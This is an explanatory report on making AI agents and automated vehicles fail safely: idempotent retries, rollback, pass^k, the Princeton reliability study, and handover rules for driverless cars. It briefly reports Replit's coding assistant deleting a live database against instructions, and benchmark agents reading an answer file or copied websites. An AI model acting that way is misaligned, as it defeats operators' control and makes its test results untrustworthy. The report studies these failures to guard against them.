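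Retrying an action is dangerous when the action changes something. Suppose an agent requests a refund and the payment service issues it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives a timeout, just as it would if the refund had failed. Retrying would be right if the refund had failed, but here it pays the customer twice. Wang points out that better reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice, because the agent has the same information in both cases.

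The standard solution is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop gives every refund a unique number, and the payment service ignores a second request with the same number. Wang tested interfaces with such protections on three families of language models. With the model and the injected fault held constant, these interfaces reduced repeated actions by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0.

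*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows that this is only a partial solution. The study replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, and interrupted them at chosen moments. In 200 comparisons involving crashes and repeated requests, the three simpler versions repeated the action 117 times each, while the full version never repeated it. The full version gave each action a fixed identity, kept a lasting record of it, and after a crash checked the target system to find out what had happened, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

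With reconciliation switched off, the software still did not repeat any actions. But in all 100 cases where a crash followed the action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. At the shop, the customer would not receive two refunds, but nobody could tell her whether she had received one. In a separate test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change of status, because the target first checked that the case was still in its previous state. A payment service that refuses to refund an order already marked "refunded" would give the same protection.

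With these safeguards, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made the system fail to save its evidence, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it would not mark an action complete without a record. That seems the right choice for refunds, as long as somebody works through the unresolved ones. The study is an unreviewed paper by a single author, and its thousands of trials reuse only 24 constructed cases, so the exact proportions mean little. The distinction between avoiding a repeated action and knowing what happened does not depend on them.

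### Rollback

If a task fails halfway, the system can try to undo the steps it has taken. A database can do this reliably for its own records if it saved the earlier state. Actions outside the database usually need a compensating action, such as reinstating an order that the agent cancelled. Supporting rollback requires extra storage and engineering, since a developer has to write and test an "undo" for every action. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the warehouse sells the item to someone else before the agent reinstates the order.

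Some actions cannot be undone. A shop can ask a stranger to return a payment, but it cannot erase the payment from the bank's records, or make a customer forget an e-mail promising a refund. A careful developer therefore puts the irreversible step last, after every check that could stop the task.

Rollback is also harder when an agent has been making mistakes for a while. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the IDC analyst Johnny Yu notes that a company has to reverse the mistakes without undoing legitimate actions from the same period. If a shop's faulty agent processed 300 refunds overnight and sent 12 to the wrong people, restoring the database from before the refunds would also erase the records of the 288 correct ones, even though the money had left the shop's account in all 300 cases.

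### Backup models, reduced service and provider outages

Most companies use a language model run by an outside provider, so they cannot repair it when it fails. ITPro reports that services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions in early September 2026, each lasting around two to three hours. A business whose agent depended on one of these services had to wait for it to recover, unless it had prepared an alternative.

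The shop could have prepared a backup model from a second provider, but a backup helps only if the two providers fail at different times. If each is unavailable for 0.5% of the year and their outages are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. A single overlapping outage of three hours is nearly 14 times that. ITPro does not give a cause for the September overlap, which may have been due to a shared weakness or to chance. Either way, a shop would be unwise to assume that outages are independent.

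A smaller model on the shop's own computers would keep working even if every provider had an outage. But it would need hardware that stands idle most of the year, and it would probably make more mistakes. The shop could limit the harm from those mistakes by letting the backup answer questions and look up orders but not send money. A confidence cut-off chosen for the main model would not carry over to the backup, so staff would need to test the backup separately.

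Switching to a backup model can also go wrong. Yu warns that, as far as he knows, login credentials and the state of an existing conversation do not simply transfer to another model. If the main model fails between cancelling an order and paying the refund, the backup has to check the shop's records to see which steps are complete. If the switch raises no alarm, customers may spend weeks with the weaker model while the service appears to be working normally. Yu recommends checking the main model's outputs when it returns, before trusting it with normal work, because the same input does not always produce the same result.

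Reduced service avoids many of these problems by doing less. With no model to answer questions, the shop would need a fixed page about its returns policy and a queue for refund requests, which would build up during an outage. At 1,000 requests a week, a three-hour outage would leave about 18 in the queue, or three hours of work at ten minutes each. A retailer with 1,000 requests an hour would have 500 hours of work after the same outage. For the small shop, an employee with access to the payment service may be a good backup, if they still know how to issue a refund by hand and the software they need does not depend on the same provider.

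AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends injecting faults at least once a month. For each fault, the operator should write down in advance which fallback should start, how much performance loss is acceptable and how long recovery may take. The shop could begin by blocking access to its model provider on a quiet morning. It would learn whether refund requests reach the queue, whether anyone receives an alert, and whether the agent pays any refund a second time when the connection returns.

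## Measuring reliability and the severity of failures

Most tests of an AI agent, with or without injected faults, produce an average score. A shop whose agent settles 90% of refund requests correctly still doesn't know whether the agent would settle the same request correctly tomorrow, or how much money went to the wrong people in the other 10%. To find out, the shop has to run each request several times and assign a cost to each failure.

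### Success once and success every time

Language models can respond differently to identical requests. Suppose the shop gives its agent the same request $k$ times, restoring the order records before each run, and each run independently succeeds with probability $p$. Researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ runs succeed pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k\qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=p^k$$

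With a 90% success rate and eight runs, pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, but pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or 43%.

Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is suitable when there is a way to identify a successful attempt. For example, a programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. A refund agent sends money on its first attempt, so pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, is more relevant. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and has to leave the database in the correct final state. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, warns that developers reported some of the τ-bench scores themselves.

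A shop will rarely receive the same message eight times, but it will receive many messages that make the same request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and refuses it on the other two. Customers with identical cases would then get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

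The figure of 43% assumes that the agent has a 90% chance on every request. Another agent might always settle ordinary purchases and always fail on gifts, which make up a tenth of requests. Its average is also 90%, but so is its pass^8. Agents with the same average can score anywhere between 43% and 90%, so the shop has to repeat its tests to find the figure. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a request, an unbiased estimate for that request is

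$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, four successes in five runs give an estimate of 6/10 for pass^2. The shop then averages these estimates over all requests in the test.

The agent that always fails on gifts is easier to make safe than one that fails at random, because a single rule can send every gift to staff. But comparing repeated runs does not expose consistent errors, and a thief who discovers one can exploit it until somebody notices.

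### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability with a score called outcome consistency. Each task scores $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of its runs that succeed, and outcome consistency is the average score across all tasks in the test.

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p=0.5$. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2$. A task the system passes half the time scores 0, and one it passes 90% of the time scores 0.64. Tasks it always fails and tasks it always passes both score 1.

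A system that fails every time thus counts as perfectly consistent. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.761 on τ-bench for the model, a small one from 2024, although it completed only 20.5% of its tasks. High consistency is desirable only when accuracy is also high.

A bigger problem for safe failure is that the formula treats fallbacks and errors alike. Suppose an agent refers a routine lamp refund to staff in four runs and pays the wrong person in the fifth. The formula counts all five runs as failures, so the agent scores a perfect 1. The shop should therefore also record how often repeated runs of a request produce at least one error. If each run has a 1% chance of a wrong payment, the chance of at least one in eight runs is $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%.

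Testing with few runs also inflates the score. After $K$ runs, the expected score is $(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)/K$, so an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.2 on average after five runs instead of 0.

The study's preprint had a mistake that worked in the opposite direction. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains that the original formula gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36 instead of zero. Anyone comparing outcome-consistency figures should check which version of the formula produced them.

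### How severe the failures are

Rabanser and colleagues measure risk with a classical formula, as do Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. A violation here means a breach of a rule that the operator has set, such as paying a refund without checking the customer's identity:

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{violation})\times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

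Because this is an average, it can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose agents A and B each settle 95% of requests correctly. In the other 5%, agent A pays the wrong person $20 for a lamp, so it loses an average of $1 per request. Agent B refers nearly all of its other requests to staff, but about once in 100,000 requests it mistakenly refunds a whole day's orders and loses $100,000, which also averages $1 per request.

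At 1,000 requests a week, agent A loses about $1,000 every week, and the shop soon notices. Agent B has a 59% chance of going a year without a loss, and a trial of 1,000 requests would miss its defect 99% of the time. A shop that could not survive a loss of $100,000 should reject agent B, even though its success rate and risk match those of agent A. A tester can show the difference by reporting the chance that one request loses more than a given amount. The chance of losing more than $200 is zero for agent A and one in 100,000 for agent B. An operator that tolerates no single loss above $200 can compare this figure directly with its limit.

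Pan and colleagues write that heavy-tailed severity is common among agents, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. They give no figures alongside this claim, but a simple model shows why it would matter. Suppose the size $X$ of a wrong payment follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails:

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{10}{x}\right)^{1.2}\qquad x\ge 10$$

Half of the wrong payments are then below $18, but the average is $60, and the largest 1% account for about 46% of the money lost. A tester who sees 50 wrong payments has a 60% chance of seeing none from that top 1%. In that case, the tester will estimate the average at about $32, roughly half its true value.

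A payment limit helps here even if nobody knows how often the agent errs. In this model, sending every refund above $200 to staff would stop fewer than 3% of the wrong payments but prevent about 55% of the loss, if staff caught the mistakes. But staff would also have to approve all the correct refunds above $200.

Severity also depends on whether anyone can reverse the damage. Rabanser and colleagues measure four broad properties of agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Pan and colleagues add recoverability, which is whether people or controls can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and governability, which is whether an operator can audit and constrain the system over time. They also propose measuring how many violations a control blocks before they have any effect outside the system. If a fraud check holds a wrong payment for an hour and staff cancel it, the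 agent has made the same mistake as if the payment had gone through, but the shop has lost only staff time.

Pan and colleagues also broaden the idea of success in all $k$ runs to require that each run leave the stored records correct and cause no side effects. They count an agent as reliable if it recognises a gap in its reasoning and calls a person, so fallbacks receive credit that they don't receive under outcome consistency.

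### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to cover all four of their properties, which is much broader than doing the required task without failure. They looked for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries, then turned them into twelve measurements. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Property | What the researchers measured |
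|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement between runs in outcome, in types of action, in order of actions, and in time and cost |
| Robustness | Share of normal accuracy kept after tool faults, changes of data format, and rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, and mildness of the violations that occur |

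They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The agents also handled 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The original set had 50 requests, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature, which controls random variation in its word choice, to zero. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the researchers injected faults at a rate of 20% or changed date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read records of the runs and looked for violations,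 such as a refund of the wrong amount.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because it could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

#### What the researchers found

Their main conclusion is that reliability improved much less than accuracy across models released over 24 months. On the dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability.

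Consistency was a persistent weakness. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. Across runs, every agent was more consistent in the types of action it chose than in their order. A changing order may not matter when an agent is looking up facts, but it is dangerous if the agent sometimes pays before checking the payee.

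Consistency also varied with the type of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, where web pages and search results give it many more ways to proceed. A company that tested an agent only on structured requests could overestimate its consistency on open-ended ones.

In the robustness tests, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the researchers injected faults. Rephrasing reduced accuracy more, with agents keeping between 76% and 96% of it. The losses were larger on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that slightly misreads an open question can start an entirely different search.

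Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across agents, so even the best agent's confidence only moderately predicted which tasks it would fail.

Recent models also committed fewer violations. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is a problem for a shop whose agent mainly handles charges and refunds. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages show how differently the measurements can change between models. Each violation figure below is 1 minus the published safety score.

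| Result on 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rephrasing | 100% | 87.2% | 100% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Rate of violations | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Mean severity of violations | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

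Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points while the rate of violations hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of cases but still scored 0.70 overall, because the overall score doesn't include safety. It got a perfect score for rephrasing mostly because its accuracy was already low and had little room to fall.

### Problems with the study's measurements

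The severity weights are the least convincing part of the study. GPT-4o rated each problem from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. GPT-4o's instructions placed a wrong output at the low end, a leak of personal data at 6 to 8, and data loss above that. A leak therefore counts only twice as much as a wrong output, and a deleted database four times as much. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its runs gets the same safety score as one that destroys data in 1% of its runs. A shop can avoid this problem by measuring severity in dollars.

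Rabanser and colleagues' description of most violations as low to moderate in severity seems too mild, at least for τ-bench. The mean severities in the table are all above 0.5, the weight for a medium violation.

Keeping safety out of the overall score also doesn't address their concern that averaging can hide rare, severe failures. Their safety score is 1 minus the risk, and risk is an average. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of runs and causes the worst possible harm in the rest scores 0.99. They sensibly recommend a hard constraint against any deterioration in safety, but an operator would need to apply it to the worst outcomes as well as to this score.

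Errors by a language-model judge matter most when violations are rare. Suppose an agent commits violations in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 4% of clean runs. The measured rate is then 5.5%, and about 70% of the flagged runs contain no violation. The researchers acknowledge that the judge has its own reliability problems and leave human validation to future work. Until that validation is done, small differences such as 5.1% versus 6.4% mean very little.

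The robustness tests have weaknesses too. In the paper's printed code, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before returning the fault to the agent, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiments used that code, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned a fault to the agent. This may be why the agents seemed so robust, while Iannillo and colleagues found severe losses under nearly permanent faults.

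Some of the differences attributed to rephrasing may come from paraphrases that changed the task. In one printed example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, according to "the most recent census data available". The paraphrase names Paris, which solves part of the puzzle, and refers only to "recent census data", which could give a different answer.

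The researchers also found faults in their own GAIA test. Agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites that had copied the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer appears both accurate and consistent. Another defect made the agents fail every spreadsheet task, which would have counted as perfect outcome consistency. These faults show how easily a test can produce misleadingly good scores. The team corrected them for the final version.

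With 26 airline tasks, the result on a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Each benchmark also used only one agent design, although AgentChaos found large differences between designs built on the same model. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at a company that uses a higher temperature to improve accuracy.

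Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measurements could have given early warning of several real accidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. They did not test the systems involved, so this is a judgment in hindsight. A short test could easily have missed a deletion that occurred once in thousands of runs.

These problems weaken the rankings more than they weaken the basic approach. In a comment to NIST on draft evaluation practices, Princeton proposed using the measurements to test properties in the agency's risk framework, which includes Measure 2.6. An organization could apply the same approach by running each of its own requests several times and using its own costs for fallbacks and errors.

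### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

One could object that none of this needs separate measurement because a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to continue, since researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. As a rough example, one agent on the dashboard has an accuracy of 50.3% and a reliability of 0.80, while another has 52.8% and 0.73.

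Data from the same dashboard support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across its 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The reliability score partly reflects accuracy by design, because it includes the Brier score, which favours agents that rarely fail. The correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, but only 0.43 for outcome consistency and 0.31 for robustness. So more capable agents tend to get higher overall scores, but an operator could not safely infer their consistency or robustness from their accuracy.

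The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scale. The worst agent already scores 0.69 on reliability, so no agent could improve on it by more than 0.31. The best agent has closed 58% of that gap. For accuracy, the best agent has closed 76% of the corresponding gap. Reliability still lags by this comparison, but by less than it does in the raw scores.

The objection is weakest on severity. An agent that handles 99.9% of 1,000 weekly requests correctly still fails about once a week, and its accuracy does not limit how much harm it can do when it fails. Even a very capable refund agent would therefore need a cap on the payments it can make.

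According to Princeton, the four models added since the preprint are all markedly more accurate than their predecessors but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced. The study does not cover OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models.

A newer model can also be less capable at a particular job. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on 711 tasks in which an agent reads a policy, checks records and changes a database. Each agent attempted every task five times, and a run succeeded only if it left the database in exactly the right state. At matched reasoning settings, Sol scored about 4 percentage points below GPT-5.5, and Terra 7 to 9 points below. GPT-5.5 had scored 3 points above GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. Toloka sells data and evaluation services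 to AI developers and designed the test itself, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. If the shop replaced GPT-5.5 with Sol, it would have to repeat its refund tests, running each request several times, before letting the new agent send money.

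## Handing control to a person and reaching a safe state in time

When an AI agent refers a refund to shop staff, they can usually take a day to deal with it. But a car that reaches its limits on a motorway keeps moving while it waits for its driver to take over, so its designers have to decide how long it will wait and what it will do if nobody responds. Standards for automated driving set numerical requirements for both.

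### The time budget for a fault

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It uses the time between a fault and the earliest moment at which the fault could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism stepped in. The car has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{react}}<t_{\text{hazard}}$$

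The reaction ends when the car reaches a safe state, or a temporary emergency mode that keeps it safe until it can.

Suppose a car's wheels are 0.9 metres from the lane marking when a steering fault makes it drift towards the marking at one metre a second. It will cross the line in 0.9 seconds unless the drift is corrected. If the car checks its steering every 0.1 seconds and a backup motor takes 0.3 seconds to correct the drift, the worst case is 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough. If it checks only once a second, the worst case is 1.3 seconds and the car would cross the line in 40% of faults, even though the average response takes only 0.8 seconds (0.5 to detect the fault and 0.3 to correct the drift).

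No driver could take over within 0.9 seconds after looking up from a screen, so the backup has to be part of the car. If one of several cameras fails, the driver may have much longer, but the car covers 300 metres in ten seconds and has to drive that distance safely without the camera. A car that relies on its driver as the fallback must therefore be fail-operational while it waits for the driver to take over.

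ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but cannot handle the situation, such as a camera in thick fog. The same time limit applies, but the problem can be harder to detect because no component has failed.

### From takeover request to standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the whole sequence for handing control to a person and reaching a safe state in cars with automated lane-keeping systems. These systems control the car's speed and steering at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between traffic moving in opposite directions. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

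The car must ask the driver to take over when it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, or an unexpected event such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It must also ask if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The table applies the regulation's time limits to a car that keeps travelling at 30 metres a second while it waits for the driver, although the regulation also allows it to slow down.

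| Time after the request | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | The car gives a visual warning with sound or vibration, and turns off entertainment on its screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 120 m | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 300 m | If the driver has not taken over, the car switches on its hazard lights and starts to stop |
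| 17.5 seconds | 412.5 m | The car is stationary, if it began braking at 10 seconds and slowed by 4 metres per second every second |

The regulation's term for the final stage is "minimum risk manoeuvre", though engineers often write "minimal-risk manoeuvre". After a severe failure, the car may begin it immediately. If the need for a handover is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. At 30 metres a second, it must make the request at least 412.5 metres before the exit.

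The limits on driver monitoring allow a longer delay. The car may take up to 30 seconds to detect that a driver is unavailable, then warn the driver for 15 seconds before requesting a takeover. With the ten-second wait, a driver who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or 1,650 metres, before the car begins to stop, and the system must be able to drive safely throughout.

The regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a crash is imminent, instead of relying on the driver. A crash counts as imminent if avoiding it requires braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres a second, stopping at that rate takes 90 metres, so the car must respond by itself if a load falls from a lorry 80 metres ahead.

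The rule on where to stop is less precise. The car must choose the place that minimises risk as far as circumstances allow, such as a hard shoulder. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach it, but a car may still stop in its own lane if it has no better option. Once stopped, it may not move again without manual input. That makes sense with a driver in the seat, but a driverless taxi has nobody on board to provide that input.

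The UN's wider regulation on automated driving, No. 185, also covers driverless vehicles, but it is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the parties do so. The official whom CTV News quotes expects it to be in force in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported its adoption in June but put its entry into force too early, at about a month away. The United States, Canada and China backed the same rules under a separate agreement.

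Regulation 185 relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. In an April 2026 proposal, the engineering association SAE noted that the draft did not require manufacturers to report cases where a car completed its fallback but stopped in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If the final text has the same gap, regulators could miss some of the most informative failures.

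### How long drivers take

Most drivers in experiments take over within ten seconds, but some need much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either watched the automated car drive or read a magazine, and took over when prompted, without any emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers watching and 6 seconds for those reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26.

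People respond faster when they have less time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of which used urgent situations. The mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from less than one second to almost 20. They vary too much for a designer to treat 2.7 seconds as a property of drivers in general.

The mean takeover time is the wrong basis for a safety limit, even if it was measured in exactly the right situation, because many drivers take longer. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for reaction times, with a median of 4.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then 5.1 seconds. If the car allowed 5.1 seconds, about 40% of drivers would be too late. About 5.5% would need more than ten seconds, 1% more than 14.4 seconds,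 and one in a thousand more than 21 seconds, during which the car would travel over 600 metres.

The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable share of late responses and make sure the car can handle those cases without the driver. Small experiments help little with this choice, since a study of 26 people cannot show how the slowest one in a thousand drivers behave. Its volunteers also knew they were in an experiment and were probably more alert than a tired commuter.

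In *Transition to manual* (2014), another simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. A driver who responds within ten seconds may therefore meet the car's time limit but still have poor control at the next bend. Regulation 157 partly addresses this by requiring the car to check that the driver is holding the steering wheel before the system switches off.

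### When pulling over caused further injury

Since no waiting time is long enough for every driver, safety depends on what the car does if the driver hasn't taken over when the wait ends. Usually, it pulls over and stops. A crash involving a driverless car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how pulling over can go wrong even without a handover to a driver.

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. In its November 2023 recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was.

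Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a car left in traffic may cause another crash. Here the collision that triggered this fallback also left a person underneath the taxi, and the software did not detect them. A faster reaction would not have helped, because the software chose the wrong safe state.

The costs suggest a cautious rule for such cases. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody is under the car, $H$ the harm from moving in that case, and $B$ the expected harm from staying in the lane. The car should stay still when

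$$pH>B$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, a chance of more than 0.01% justifies staying put. Few detectors could reliably rule out so small a chance after a crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. Regulators revoked its permit, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

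### When hundreds of cars ask for help at once

Stopping can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars sometimes also send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

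The most detailed public account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing that includes figures from Waymo. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to collect it. The city assumes up to 64 stoppages required collection. It does not know how long the stoppages lasted because Waymo claims the detailed data are confidential.

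One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street on the way to a fire, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation itself. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but most reports of stalled cars came between 6 and 8 p.m., so suspending a service evidently does not clear the cars from the road.

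A Waymo representative told regulators that the company's cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's dispatch records are consistent with this. They list three incidents, but the city warns that its staff were too busy to record everything. Even three such incidents are serious, and counting successful junction crossings would not reveal any of them.

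#### Why the queue grows so quickly

Remote assistance is affordable because few cars normally need it at the same time. If each car in a fleet of 800 asks for help every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer, staff receive about 400 requests an hour and ten people can answer 600. During a blackout, each car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. The fleet would then send well over 4,000 requests an hour if no car had to wait, but the ten staff could still answer only 600.

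A car that is waiting for an answer does not reach another junction, so the queue eventually stops growing. A standard result in queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average wait. If $N$ is the number of cars, $X$ the number of answers per hour, and $D$, $W$ and $S$ the hours that each car spends driving, waiting and receiving help in each cycle, then

$$N=X(D+W+S)\quad\Rightarrow\quad W=\frac{800}{600}-\frac{1}{6}-\frac{1}{60}=1.15\text{ hours}$$

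The average wait is 69 minutes, and about 690 of the 800 cars are waiting at any moment. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's actual queue was clearly less severe for most cars. But the example shows that a team that comfortably handles ordinary demand can leave most of a fleet stationary when one cause affects every car.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for each car on its own, since it is cautious to ask for help at a confusing junction. But Waymo designed the cars to depend on a shared team, and testing one car at a time would not have exposed the risk of that dependence. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, adds that some taxis blocked others, so staff might have had to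 free them in a particular order. A system that treats every car as independent may not be able to do that.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies, Cyprus Mail reports. In the example above, eliminating the queue would take more than 70 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo has instead reduced its cars' need to contact staff. It can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions on their own, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

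Waymo's change is cheaper and works immediately for every car. However, it removes a human check in unusual conditions, and it helps only if the company recognises the emergency and has suitable instructions ready. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and disable the mobile network at the same time. The change also would not fix the hotline. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls without getting an effective response.

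#### Fleet stoppages in 2026

Fleets have since stalled for other reasons. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 1 April 2026) reports that more than 100 taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction". Nobody was hurt, but some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were too frightened to get out. One passenger was told on screen that help would come within five minutes, but nobody came. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a fast road, even when the fault is the same.

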